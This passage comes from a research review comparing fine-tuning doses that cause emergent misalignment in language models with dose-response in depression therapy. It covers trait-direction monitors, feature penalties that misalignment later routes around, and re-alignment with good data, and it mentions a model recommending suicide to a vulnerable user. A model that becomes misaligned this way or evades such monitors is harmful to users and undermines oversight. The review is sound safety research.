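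The turn can be measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the adapter's position at a given step, one to its position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. If the adapter moves in a straight line, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. In a plot of the cosine over training, a sudden turn appears as a spike in a curve that otherwise stays near −1.

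Another possible signal is the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. Arnold and Lörch (2025) reported that behavior changed later than the peak in the gradient's size suggested. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch attributed only about 3% of the total change in behavior to alignment, and found that alignment worsened last, at about 97% of training, after changes in style and persona had peaked. The gradient peak might therefore mainly reflect the model learning a new style. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own code runs, the last clean checkpoint came about halfway through training on average, so the two studies agree on the order but not the timing.

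In July 2026, Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the internal signals by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The small adapter turned at about step 200 of the first training phase, and the gradient spiked once at about the same point, though they considered the spike spurious. Neither signal matched the rise in misaligned answers. When they continued training on good advice and then on bad advice again, the adapter's direction kept swinging, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They concluded that these signals do not consistently predict misalignment.

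Their test of the match was not very precise. They compare the turn at step 200 in the small adapter with misalignment rates from a larger one. They also report testing behavior only at every 25th checkpoint. If that refers to the checkpoints they saved every five steps, the tests were 125 steps apart, too far to tell whether behavior jumped near step 200. Nadaf objects that they had no baseline for how much an adapter's direction varies by chance, although the phases with good advice partly provide one.

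Turns also occurred during training on good advice, so the replication is good evidence that an adapter can turn without a lasting change in alignment. It is weaker evidence that misalignment never begins abruptly.

Other internal measurements track behavior more closely. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem and colleagues measured activations every ten steps in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They recorded movement along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, then trained a statistical model to predict the misalignment rate from that movement. On three datasets not used in that training, 24 runs ended up with misalignment rates above 6%. In 20 of them, the statistical model raised an alarm before the rate crossed 6% or as it did.

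The monitor worked because it used the pattern across all seven directions. Total movement would not have been enough, since two runs of the same Llama model had moved equally far along the main direction, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations considerably. The monitor may need recalibration for other models or training methods.

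### Misalignment and falling loss

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on datasets that included insecure code, bad medical and financial advice, and unpopular answers from an online chemistry forum. In most cases, misalignment increased gradually, by roughly the same amount each time the training loss halved. Some curves fluctuated, and Phi-4's loss on financial advice fell quickly and then levelled off.

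This seems to conflict with the finding that misalignment appears after a model has learned the task. The two results can both be true, however, because a task score has a ceiling that the loss doesn't share. Suppose that at one point in a program the model must choose between a secure and an insecure line:

| Probability of the insecure line | Task score | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
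| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Raising the task score from 50% to 90% divides the loss by about 6.6, while raising it from 90% to 99% divides the loss by more than 10. If misalignment follows the logarithm of the loss, more of it appears between 90% and 99%, when the task looks nearly finished. The example exaggerates the effect, because no model can predict every word of an answer and real training loss therefore falls much less. It still suggests why misalignment had almost no correlation with task progress in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs (r = 0.07 on average).

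Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn the same bad advice with less misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate during a run, and looked for pairs in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but about 2 points with 320 questions on harmful topics. The apparent advantage was mostly noise from the small test, and none of the schedules taught the model the advice without also causing misalignment.

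The correlation between loss and harmlessness also varied by question set. It was 0.83 on the 24 standard questions, 0.75 on the 320 harmful topics, and 0.51 on 200 ordinary questions from users. These positive correlations mean that higher loss went with more harmless answers.

These results have two limits as evidence about dose. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the points on their main curves are checkpoints from one run or the ends of separate runs, so the curves may not show how misalignment develops within a run. Loss is also an outcome of training, like children's progress on the working-memory task, rather than a dose that researchers can set. Plotting misalignment against loss shows that learning the advice and becoming misaligned occur together, but it does not show how many steps either takes.

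### What the first step already does

To see whether the change begins at the first training step, Nadaf calculated the first update that fine-tuning on insecure code would make to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He also calculated how that update would shift the probability of prewritten misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, on 75 questions unrelated to code. The update already shifted probability toward the misaligned answers.

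It also pushed slightly harder than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The difference had the same sign for 69% of the questions, which is very unlikely to be chance, but it was only about 7% of the push both versions shared.

Most of the push toward misaligned answers had nothing to do with bad intentions in the training data. Nadaf measured how closely each first training step matched the direction that favors misaligned answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Insecure code scored 0.019, harmless chat scored 0.023, and insecure code that he had disconnected from the requests scored 0.032. A random direction scored 0.000003. All three kinds of text therefore pushed this model slightly toward misaligned answers, and harmless chat did so more than the original insecure code.

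The first step also predicted which questions would change most later. Across questions, its push correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shift that Nadaf measured during actual training. The relationship was as steep at step 20 as at step 375, so this part of the shift had levelled off after 320 examples, with no visible threshold. But training on the educational version produced the same pattern, and after 375 steps the model trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than the one trained on the educational version.

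Nadaf's measure shows change at step 1, while Schreiber and Goldstein's shows none in DeepSeek-V3.1 until after step 8. Both results can be correct, because Nadaf measures shifts in probability too small to affect most sampled answers, and Schreiber and Goldstein subtract any change that also occurs during training on secure code. In Nadaf's model, that subtraction would remove nearly all of the early shift.

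### An inferred author or accumulated side effects

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why narrow training changes behavior so broadly. One, the inference account, builds on the same idea as OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature, that a model can imitate many kinds of authors. On this account, text that is competent but consistently harmful is evidence about its author, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model toward imitating a reckless author on every subject.

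According to the accumulation account, broad misalignment is a by-product of training on a narrow task. Each update changes whatever weights help with that task. Some of those weights also affect unrelated answers, so side effects build up as training continues.

The two accounts suggest different dose-response curves, although Nadaf does not work these out in full. For inference, suppose the odds that the author is reckless begin at 1 to 1,000, and every bad example is three times as likely to come from a reckless author as from a careful one. Each example then triples the odds:

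| Bad examples | Odds of a reckless author | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 10 | 59 | 98% |

Each example strengthens the evidence by the same factor, but the probability stays low until a threshold, then rises and levels off. If a request presents the code as teaching material, a careful author is just as likely to have written it, so the odds stay the same no matter how many examples follow. Fine-tuning does not calculate probabilities this way, so the numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. On this account, the effect depends on how much the examples reveal about their author, and repeating an example should add little.

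If side effects accumulate over training steps, they should grow with the number and size of those steps, including steps on repeated examples. This growth should begin at step 1 and slow as the gradient shrinks. The purpose stated in a request should matter much less, because nearly identical code requires nearly identical updates.

Schreiber and Goldstein's two patterns resemble the inference and accumulation accounts. The pattern where the model learns a general tendency early on fits inference, and late spillover from continued training fits accumulation. The match is loose, though, because the inference curve also stays close to zero at the beginning, so a late onset is compatible with both accounts.

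Nadaf thinks his results favor inference. His strongest evidence comes from removing the persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. He had found these directions before training by having the model read identical answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The misalignment rate after fine-tuning was 0.0% with these directions removed, 27.7% with nothing removed, and 27.5% with the same number of random directions removed.

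However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained on. Nadaf can't rule out that the intervention left the model unable to play any bad character. In that case, the model didn't learn the narrow behavior that could have caused side effects, and the test wouldn't distinguish between the two accounts.

The push at the first step is similarly ambiguous. Nadaf treats it as evidence for inference because the link to misaligned answers exists before training begins, but side effects that build up from the start would produce it too. Only the 7% difference between insecure and educational code is specific evidence that the model infers something about the data's author. His experiment with four domains adds a little support. If the model is making such an inference, the same amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers several subjects, since recklessness in all of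 them is stronger evidence about the author. The log probabilities of misaligned answers moved slightly that way, but the judged answers did not confirm it.

Paulo and colleagues' experiment with 59 repeated examples suggests that both processes matter. Training on those examples had a large effect only after many steps, as expected if the effect accumulates, but training on the 59 least influential examples for a similar number of steps had almost no effect. Nadaf also combines the two processes, concluding that the inferred author adds a small effect to a broad drift that any fine-tuning causes and that he does not explain.

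Nadaf has not measured when the author-specific part enters. The total weight changes of three finished misaligned models point toward misaligned answers five to seven times less directly than a first step on insecure code does, so the first step is a poor guide to the rest of the run. He proposes tracking the persona directions across checkpoints to see whether they change early, as they should if they reflect evidence about an author, or keep growing throughout training.

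## Learning rate and repeated passes over the data

Counting steps or examples measures a dose only if the steps are comparable. Two researchers can train the same model on the same 6,000 examples but give it very different doses by choosing different learning rates and numbers of epochs. For example, tripling the number of epochs and raising the learning rate tenfold makes the nominal dose thirty times as large.

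### Equal sums, different endpoints

Two training runs can produce different models even when their learning rates, summed over all steps, are equal. Suppose both runs go through 6,400 examples once. Run A takes 100 steps with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00004, while Run B takes 400 steps with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The sum is 0.004 for both runs.

The runs would end at the same point if every step had the same direction and its length depended only on the rate. In fact, the training program works out a new direction and length after each step, starting from wherever the model now is. A toy model with one weight shows why that matters. The weight starts at 0, its best value is 1, and each step covers the remaining distance multiplied by the learning rate. In every row of the table, the rates add up to 2:

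| Steps | Learning rate | Final value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.88 |

The single large step overshoots and ends as far from the target as it began, while the twenty small steps stop short. Real training adjusts steps in more complicated ways. A real model also has billions of weights, so a high rate can overshoot in some directions and fall short in others. Smaller batches make each step's direction noisier, so more of the movement cancels out.

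Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, matched two training recipes in roughly this way. Their usual recipe shows a model 5,900 examples once in batches of 64, which takes 93 steps, while the learning rate falls linearly from 0.000075 to zero. For longer runs, they kept the rate constant at half the starting value. Summed over the steps of one epoch, the learning rate comes to about 0.0035 in both recipes, but the falling rate reaches three quarters of that total by the middle of the epoch, while the constant rate reaches half. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the match rough and draw no conclusions from comparing the two recipes.

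### GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate

Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate for GPT-4o because they could not stop its training early. At 0.03 times the default rate, the gap in alignment between the models trained on secure and insecure code shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, a reduction of 76.5%. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the narrow task of writing insecure code.

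If misalignment were proportional to the learning rate, training at 3% of the default rate would have left a gap of only 0.07 points. The actual gap was eight times as large, so the curve must flatten somewhere between the two rates. The task curve flattens even sooner. Smooth curves of diminishing returns would fit both results if task learning approached its ceiling about 14 times as fast as misalignment did. A threshold somewhere below the default rate would also fit them. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, so the shape of the curve remains unknown. They estimate that testing several rates would remove 85 to 95% of the misalignment, but they extrapolated that estimate from other models.

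The size of the reduction is also less certain than it looks. In their replication of the original experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein report a gap of 13.4 percentage points for GPT-4o on what appears to be the same test. That would be 1.34 points on the ten-point scale, and a fall from 1.34 to 0.56 would be a reduction of 58%.

The lower rate may have helped because the model followed the same path but did not go as far along it, or because slower training led it to a narrower solution, in which it writes insecure code without changing much else. The GPT-4o result fits both explanations. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that lower rates might produce narrower solutions in the runs where truthfulness fell from the start, but they did not test this.

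The learning rate may also affect the comparison between models. Each open model had its own rate, set by a rule of thumb, so the models did not all receive the same nominal dose. If the rule suits some model sizes better than others, it could account for part of the link between size and misalignment.

### Schedules and training loss

If slower training leads to a narrower solution, some learning-rate schedules should teach a model the same data with less misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found no such schedule in their runs on risky financial advice, which took about 300 steps each. In some runs, the rate rose for 5, 30 or 80 steps and then declined smoothly, sometimes with jumps back up. In others, it rose and fell in repeated cycles. The peak rates were 0.00001 and 0.00003.

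With 200 ordinary user questions, runs scored at most about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than runs with a higher training loss. For this model and dataset, the schedule seems to affect alignment mainly by changing how well the model predicts the training answers. Training loss is therefore a better measure of the effective dose than the number of steps or the learning rate.

The test was fairly weak, however. Cyclic schedules with the same peak rate produced almost identical loss curves, and smoothly declining schedules ended with similar losses despite early differences. Runs that learn so similarly will probably not differ much in alignment either. Loss also accounted for only about 56% of the variance in harmlessness between runs on the 320 questions about harmful topics, and some of the rest may be noise.

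This result is consistent with the GPT-4o experiment. Zhang and colleagues looked only for runs with both lower loss and better alignment. GPT-4o at the reduced rate learned slightly less of its task, so it probably had a higher loss and would not have counted as an exception. Misalignment could also grow a lot over the last 2.3% of task performance, because the loss can still fall substantially over that range.

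Training loss also works poorly as a measure of dose when the data change, since a model can lower its loss on harmless arithmetic as well as on harmful advice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tested whether loss alone could predict which checkpoints would give misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The predictor, calibrated on four datasets and tested on three others, missed 47% of these checkpoints and falsely flagged 16% of the others.

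The total size of the weight change did no better, missing 50% of the dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms on 17% of the safe ones. Using the size of the change in each layer separately cut the misses to 17%, and using movement along the seven trait directions cut them to 2%. The danger therefore depends on how far the model moves in particular directions, which is affected by both the data and the training settings.

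The same study shows that step counts carry over poorly between training methods. Movement along the trait directions built up over roughly 60 steps when the researchers trained LoRA adapters, but levelled off within 10 when they trained all of a model's weights. A monitor calibrated on the adapters then missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints.

### What a second pass adds

Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide the clearest evidence on epochs, although they were studying a way to prevent misalignment. Like the OpenAI researchers who found the toxic persona feature, they used a sparse autoencoder. With it, they identified 20 features in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could raise or lower misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model on incorrect financial advice and added a penalty to the training loss whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction.

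After one epoch without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. A penalty strength of 1,000 lowered this to 21%, and 100,000 lowered it to 2.8%. The model still learned to give incorrect financial advice.

Misalignment gradually returned with more epochs on the same 5,900 examples, even under strong penalties. A model trained with a penalty strength of 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time after two epochs, compared with 21% after one epoch under a weaker penalty. The second epoch seems to have undone much of the protection, although the two runs used different learning-rate schedules.

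The penalty stayed near zero throughout the longer runs, so the 20 features remained suppressed. Misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer above the one they were controlling, but it disappeared when they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's during generation. They conclude that the model had learned other patterns, in that layer or earlier ones, with the same effect. When they penalized 100 features, including some from the relapsed model, misalignment stayed lower across epochs.

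A test after one epoch can therefore make a safeguard look more durable than it is. The second pass contained no new examples, so the relapse also fits accumulated side effects better than it fits the model inferring something about who wrote the data. However, the penalty may only have delayed a change that an unprotected model makes in its first epoch. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also did not train a comparison model whose second pass used 5,900 new examples, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of more training steps.

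Paulo and colleagues' experiment with 59 examples of bad career advice is a more extreme case of repetition. They went through the examples about 100 times to match the number of updates in the full run. Repetition can evidently make a small amount of harmful data act like a large dose, but only with examples as influential as the ones they selected.

The runs in the monitoring study lasted two epochs of 1,000 examples each. Each run had 13 checkpoints, one every ten steps, so an epoch took a little over 60 steps. The adapters' movement along the trait directions built up over about that many steps, so the second epoch seems to have added little movement. This suggests a plateau, although a falling learning rate could also have caused the movement to level off.

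### When answers fall apart

Researchers can raise the dose only so far, because too high a learning rate or very long training makes a model's answers incoherent. They usually exclude incoherent answers from the misalignment count, so the top of a dose-response curve depends partly on how they handle these answers.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the researchers chose learning rates that kept answers coherent. They aimed for about 20% of answers at the end of training to be excluded as incoherent text, refusals or stray code. Their default rate was 0.00004. They halved it for Llama and for the larger model Phi-4 when training on insecure code, because the default rate badly damaged those models' output.

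This is a sensible way to get usable answers, but it means that the highest dose in the study is the highest one at which the answers stayed usable. A curve that is still rising at that point may still be far from its plateau. The choice also complicates comparisons between datasets. For example, the two Llama runs that moved equally far ended at 4% and 29% misalignment, but the 4% run had trained on insecure code at half the other's learning rate.

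Exclusions also leave fewer answers to count. The researchers asked each checkpoint 72 questions, once each. If they excluded 20% of the answers, about 58 remained, and a checkpoint crossed the 6% line with four misaligned answers but not with three.

As in Nadaf's persona experiment, garbled answers can make a misalignment rate fall although the model has not recovered. Whether they do depends on the denominator. In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers at each of four learning rates:

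| Learning rate | Incoherent answers | Coherent misaligned answers | Share of all answers | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 19 | 19% | 20% |
| Medium | 20 | 32 | 32% | 40% |
| High | 60 | 24 | 24% | 60% |
| Very high | 90 | 7 | 7% | 70% |

Misaligned answers peak as a share of all answers at the medium learning rate, but keep rising as a share of coherent answers. The last figure for coherent answers is based on only ten answers, which may also be unrepresentative. If the model starts producing gibberish first on questions that invite harmful answers, the share of coherent answers will understate how misaligned it has become.

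Average scores have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues asked their judge to rate each answer for alignment and harmlessness. They told the judge that gibberish alone is not harmful but gave no such instruction for alignment, and they acknowledge that the alignment score depends partly on coherence. A learning rate high enough to garble the answers could therefore make a model look both less aligned and more harmless.

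Calculating the worst case can limit the distortion. As a check on their method, Ustaomeroglu and Qu add the shares of misaligned and incoherent answers, counting off-topic and absurd answers as incoherent. At the strongest penalty, 2.8% of answers were misaligned and 12% were incoherent. Even if every incoherent answer were counted as misaligned, the total would be about 15%, still well below the 40% without the penalty. The same sum would show whether incoherent answers alone could explain a fall in measured misalignment at the highest learning rates.

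## How lasting the change is and how much it takes to reverse it

Patients can get worse again over time after therapy ends, even if no one tries to undo its effects, whereas a fine-tuned model stays as training left it until someone trains it again.

### Relapse after therapy for depression

A relapse is the return of a depressive episode after its symptoms have lifted. Researchers call it a recurrence if the patient had been well for at least four months, though many studies count the two together. *Reducing Relapse and Recurrence in Unipolar Depression* (Vittengl, Clark and colleagues, 2007) pooled 28 studies with 1,880 adults. Among patients who had responded to cognitive therapy and then stopped it, 29% relapsed within one year and 54% within two. If both figures describe the same patients, 71 of every 100 were still well after the first year and 25 of those 71 (35%) relapsed in the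 second, so the yearly risk did not fall. However, the two figures may come from different studies.

Later estimates are mostly lower. *Durability of treatment effects following internet‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy* reports that Wojnarowski, Firth and colleagues found relapse rates between 18.5% and 46.5% within two years in *Predictors of depression relapse and recurrence after cognitive behavioural therapy*. For primary care, *Incidence of Major Depressive Disorder Relapse* gives an average of 42% after cognitive behavioral therapy, though the underlying studies disagreed widely. *Relapse rates after psychotherapy for depression* (Steinert, Hofmann and colleagues, 2014) found that relapse was still fairly common more than two years after psychotherapy, but less common than after other treatments.

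These relapse counts overstate how much improvement patients lose, because they include patients who have one bad spell in the first year and are well throughout the second year.

In World Psychiatry (2026), Cuijpers and colleagues instead compared average outcomes across 191 randomized trials with 33,691 participants. According to psychiatrist David Gratzer's summary, the gap between therapy and control groups peaked at 0.55 standard deviations 12 weeks after random assignment. It narrowed to 0.39 by about one year, or about 70% of the peak, and then stayed much the same. The gap was still statistically significant after 8.3 years. However, only 52 of the 534 follow-up measurements, about a tenth, came later than 12 months, so there is much less evidence for the later results.

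The gap between the treated and control groups can also narrow because the control group improves, even if no treated patient gets worse. Many depressed people recover within a year without therapy, and people on a waiting list often get therapy once the trial is over.

Psychotherapy's effects on depression seem to last longer than those of antidepressants. *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* (Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 randomized trials that followed patients for at least 12 months after treatment. Relapse or recurrence was 42% less likely after psychotherapy than after antidepressants (risk ratio 0.58, interval 0.38 to 0.89). In one trial, 21% of patients relapsed within two years of cognitive therapy, compared with 50% of those who had taken antidepressants. Most of the individual trials found no significant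 difference, though, and patients could get any other treatment during follow-up.

### A longer first course, or sessions afterwards

It is unclear whether a larger initial dose lowers relapse. Bruijniks, Hollon and colleagues compared one session a week with two, which tested the spacing of sessions rather than their number. The early advantage of two sessions a week faded over 24 months, possibly because the once-weekly group caught up, and relapse did not differ significantly between the groups.

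PsyDos compared 25 sessions with 50, but so many of its patients sought extra therapy that its two-year results can't show whether 50 sessions protect better against relapse. Routine records are even less useful. If the slow improvers who stay in therapy longer are also more likely to relapse, long therapy will look like a cause of relapse.

The evidence for continuing therapy after patients have improved is stronger. *Cost-effectiveness of nurse-led self-help for recurrent depression in the primary care setting* cites another result from Vittengl and colleagues. Among patients who had responded to treatment, 40% of those who continued cognitive behavioral therapy had a recurrence over an average of 153 weeks, compared with 73% of those who received only assessments or clinical management. At face value, continuing therapy prevented one recurrence for every three patients who continued.

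*Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression* found a smaller benefit in 21 comparisons with 2,715 patients. Relapse-prevention therapy lowered the risk of relapse by 24% compared with usual care over an average of 16 months. About 35% of patients relapsed despite the therapy, which implies that roughly 46% would relapse under usual care and that about nine patients would need the therapy to prevent one relapse. The benefit was probably smaller partly because usual care, unlike assessment alone, can include antidepressants or other therapy.

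The benefit also depends on a patient's history. In *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention*, cognitive behavioral therapy halved the rate of new episodes among patients in remission during the first 12 months (hazard ratio 0.50). Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy worked better than control conditions only for patients with three or more past episodes. Such patients may remain at high risk even after a useful treatment. The nurse-led self-help paper describes a trial of preventive cognitive therapy in which 75% of treated patients with at least four past episodes had another within five and a half years, compared with 95% under usual care.

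All these comparisons are between some additional therapy and none, so they don't show how many sessions are enough. Continuation sessions, like ACTIVE's booster sessions, both add to the dose and spread it over a longer time.

### Undoing misalignment with good examples

Answering questions does not change a model's weights, so a model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time today will do so next year too, apart from chance variation. Models have no counterpart to human relapse or natural recovery. To remove the change permanently, a developer has to alter the weights, usually by re-alignment, which means fine-tuning the model on good examples until the misaligned behavior becomes less frequent.

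Wang and colleagues at OpenAI misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment rate was 0.1%, which they attribute to a single ambiguous answer. In a separate run, 35 steps of training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though insecure code had caused the misalignment.

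The paper gives three different figures for the amount of good data. The main text gives 120 samples for the 35 steps of secure code, but 35 steps at a batch size of 4 is 140 samples. The total would be 120 after 30 steps, at the previous test of the model. An overview of the experiments reports that 200 samples fully suppressed misalignment, which would take 50 steps. The "few hundred" in the abstract seems to be a loose summary of the same result. The best-documented figure is 140, since it follows from the number of steps and the batch size.

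Re-alignment took 140 good examples, about 2% of the 6,000 bad ones used for misalignment, but 37% as many training steps. This assumes that misalignment used Wang and colleagues' normal batch size of 64, at which 6,000 examples would take 94 steps. Part of re-alignment's apparent efficiency may therefore come from its smaller batches, which allow more updates per example.

The 35 steps of re-alignment also did not undo all the misaligned behavior. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider set of 179 prompts, every kind of misaligned behavior fell during re-alignment, but some kinds were still above their normal level after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The toxic persona feature became less active during training on health advice but did not return to its original level.

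The target effect, writing insecure code, depended on which good data was used for re-alignment. The model re-aligned on secure code ended up less likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned on good health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another domain mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while good data from the same domain reverses more of the original training. A developer who checked only for broad misalignment could therefore miss a model that still writes insecure code.

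The fact that health advice works at all is some evidence that misalignment from different domains has a common cause, such as the toxic persona feature. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this kind of explanation. In its experiments, no general direction of misalignment carried over between models, and the misalignment was fundamentally different from a change of persona. Health advice could also work without a common cause, by making ordinary helpful answers more probable on every subject.

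### What remains after 10,000 good conversations

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The more of these conversations the model was trained on, the less misaligned it became, and after 10,000 it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions.

With the template that made questions look like coding tasks, 0.41% of the model's answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. This misalignment remained even though the good examples outnumbered the bad ones. The test used eight questions with 100 answers each, and the researchers repeated the training three times. If the percentage covers all 2,400 answers, about ten were misaligned. Misalignment was substantial on only two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues point to similar context-dependent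 misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 after training a model on human feedback.

The good conversations did not resemble coding tasks, so they may have left the model's behavior on such tasks partly unchanged. This fits another result from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful the closer a test question was to the center of the bad training data in the original model's internal representation. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. If some misalignment remains after re-alignment, it is most likely to appear on questions that resemble the bad data.

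### Longer answers and the July 2026 challenge

Rao and colleagues challenged the idea that re-alignment is quick and lasting, using the runs in which they switched from risky financial advice to safe answers and back. The results at first seemed to support the idea, since misalignment fell sharply within about 40 safe examples and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths and repeated the experiment, training on the risky answers misaligned the re-aligned model again. Its apparent immunity had come largely from the difference in length. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* similarly found that the format of the training data strongly affects how much misalignment it causes.

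Rao and colleagues don't explain how length has this effect. Longer answers contain more text to learn from, so 40 long examples may be a larger dose than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to write longer answers, and the judge may have scored those higher.

The figure of 40 examples is uncertain too. Rao and colleagues place the drop at step 5, so 40 examples would mean eight per step. That roughly fits the 700 or so steps they needed for 6,000 examples, but they list a batch size of 2, which would put the drop at only 10 examples. It is also unclear how they measured a drop at step 5, since their tests seem to have been far apart.

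They conclude that rapid re-alignment largely disappears once answer lengths match. However, they still describe a trend toward re-alignment in the matched data, and they give no new estimate of how many examples re-alignment takes. Their evidence is clearer that a re-aligned model can become misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues used one base model and mainly financial advice, though they mention similar trends with bad medical advice. They did not test GPT-4o or re-alignment after insecure code, so their results don't overturn OpenAI's. But they are a reason to check OpenAI's result for similar problems, especially the run with health advice, which differs from code in length and format as well as subject. Wang and colleagues didn't train their re-aligned models on bad data again, so their experiment shows that good data can suppress misalignment but not that it protects against more bad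 data.

### Good data in models that were never misaligned

GPT-4o behaved better before it was made misaligned, so it can return to an earlier state, much as a depressed patient's extraversion may return to normal on recovery. Good answers were already probable before the harmful fine-tuning, so a few examples may be enough to bring them back. Rao and colleagues found that safe advice produced smaller gradients than risky advice, which fits this explanation. The closest counterpart to therapy that improves someone's personality beyond its original level would be training a model that was never misaligned on a little good data from one subject and finding that it behaves better on many subjects.

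Most tests of misalignment can't detect whether training on good data improves a model that is already aligned. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct code or correct advice, none of the resulting models became misaligned. But the original model already gave almost no misaligned answers to the test questions, so its score had little room to improve.

The deception test that Hu and colleagues used with their mixtures of bad medical advice left more room for improvement. Training on ordinary instruction data alone reduced deceptive answers by only about five for Qwen and two for Llama, which could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues' comparisons imply that Qwen's honesty score rose by about 7% or more, which is a little more encouraging. But the ordinary dataset had about 10,000 examples, so this is not evidence that a small amount of data is enough.

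Wang and colleagues also studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few specific failings, including recommending suicide to a vulnerable user. This model had room to improve, but fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made it more misaligned. The ordinary GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on such text. Nobody had selected the text as examples of especially good behavior, so the results don't rule out a benefit from better data.

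Wang and colleagues found that any fine-tuning, even on correct data, increased some problems, such as made-up facts. They therefore subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code when they measured the effects of training on insecure code.

Training on good data first did not provide much protection either. In some runs, Rao and colleagues trained the model on safe financial advice before risky advice. It still became misaligned when they switched to the risky advice, and its misalignment rate fluctuated more than in the runs that began with bad data.

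## Human and model curves compared on one scale

Nothing converts a therapy session into training steps, but studies of people and of models both have a target effect, and that effect can serve as the measure of progress. The comparison takes the dose at which the target effect has reached 90% of its final size and asks how much of the final spillover is already present:

share = spillover at that dose ÷ spillover at the highest dose tested

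A share near 90% means that spillover moves with the target, and a much lower share means that it lags. If even the highest dose produces no spillover, the share cannot be calculated.

Spillover can lag behind the target effect even without a threshold. If both effects approach their ceilings exponentially, with spillover moving at k times the target's speed, then spillover reaches a share 1 − 0.1^k of its ceiling by the time the target effect reaches 90% of its own. That share is 90% if the speeds are equal, 68% if spillover is half as fast, and 21% if it is a tenth as fast.

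Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of human intervention doses with fine-tuning doses, so the table sets separate studies side by side. An entry is marked "measured" if researchers observed it directly, "estimated" if it follows from their results with added assumptions, and "unknown" if the results don't support even a rough figure.

| Trained or treated | Spillover | Share present at 90% of the target effect | Status | Pattern |
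|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, in therapy | Personality traits | Nearly 100% | Estimated | Moves with the target or ahead of it |
| A chosen trait, through weekly challenges | The other four traits | No clear growth in 18 of 20 pairings | Measured | Mostly fails to appear |
| Working memory, 20 sessions | Reasoning | None at the end | Measured | Fails to appear |
| Visual speed, 10 to 18 sessions | Dementia | About 0%, possibly up to 73% | Estimated | May lag |
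| Mindfulness | Depression, anxiety, stress | No figure | Unknown | Flat over the doses tested |
| Delinquency, in the Cambridge-Somerville program | Drinking, illness, early death | No figure | Unknown | Unclear |
| Insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 | General alignment | Near 0% | Estimated | Lags |
| Insecure code, GPT-4o at two learning rates | General alignment | Below 24%, or below 42% | Estimated | Lags |
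| Insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second run | Truthfulness | Probably near 90% | Estimated | Moves with the target |
| Insecure code, seven other open models | General alignment | None detected at the end | Measured | Fails to appear |
| Narrow bad data, judged by training loss | Harmlessness | Roughly 72 to 86% | Estimated | Moves with the target, slightly behind |
| Reckless medical advice, 12 open models | General alignment | No figure | Unknown | Starts early |
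| Mixtures of good and bad data | General alignment | No figure | Unknown | Unclear |

All the percentages are estimates. The only measured entries are those where spillover did not appear.

### How the estimates work

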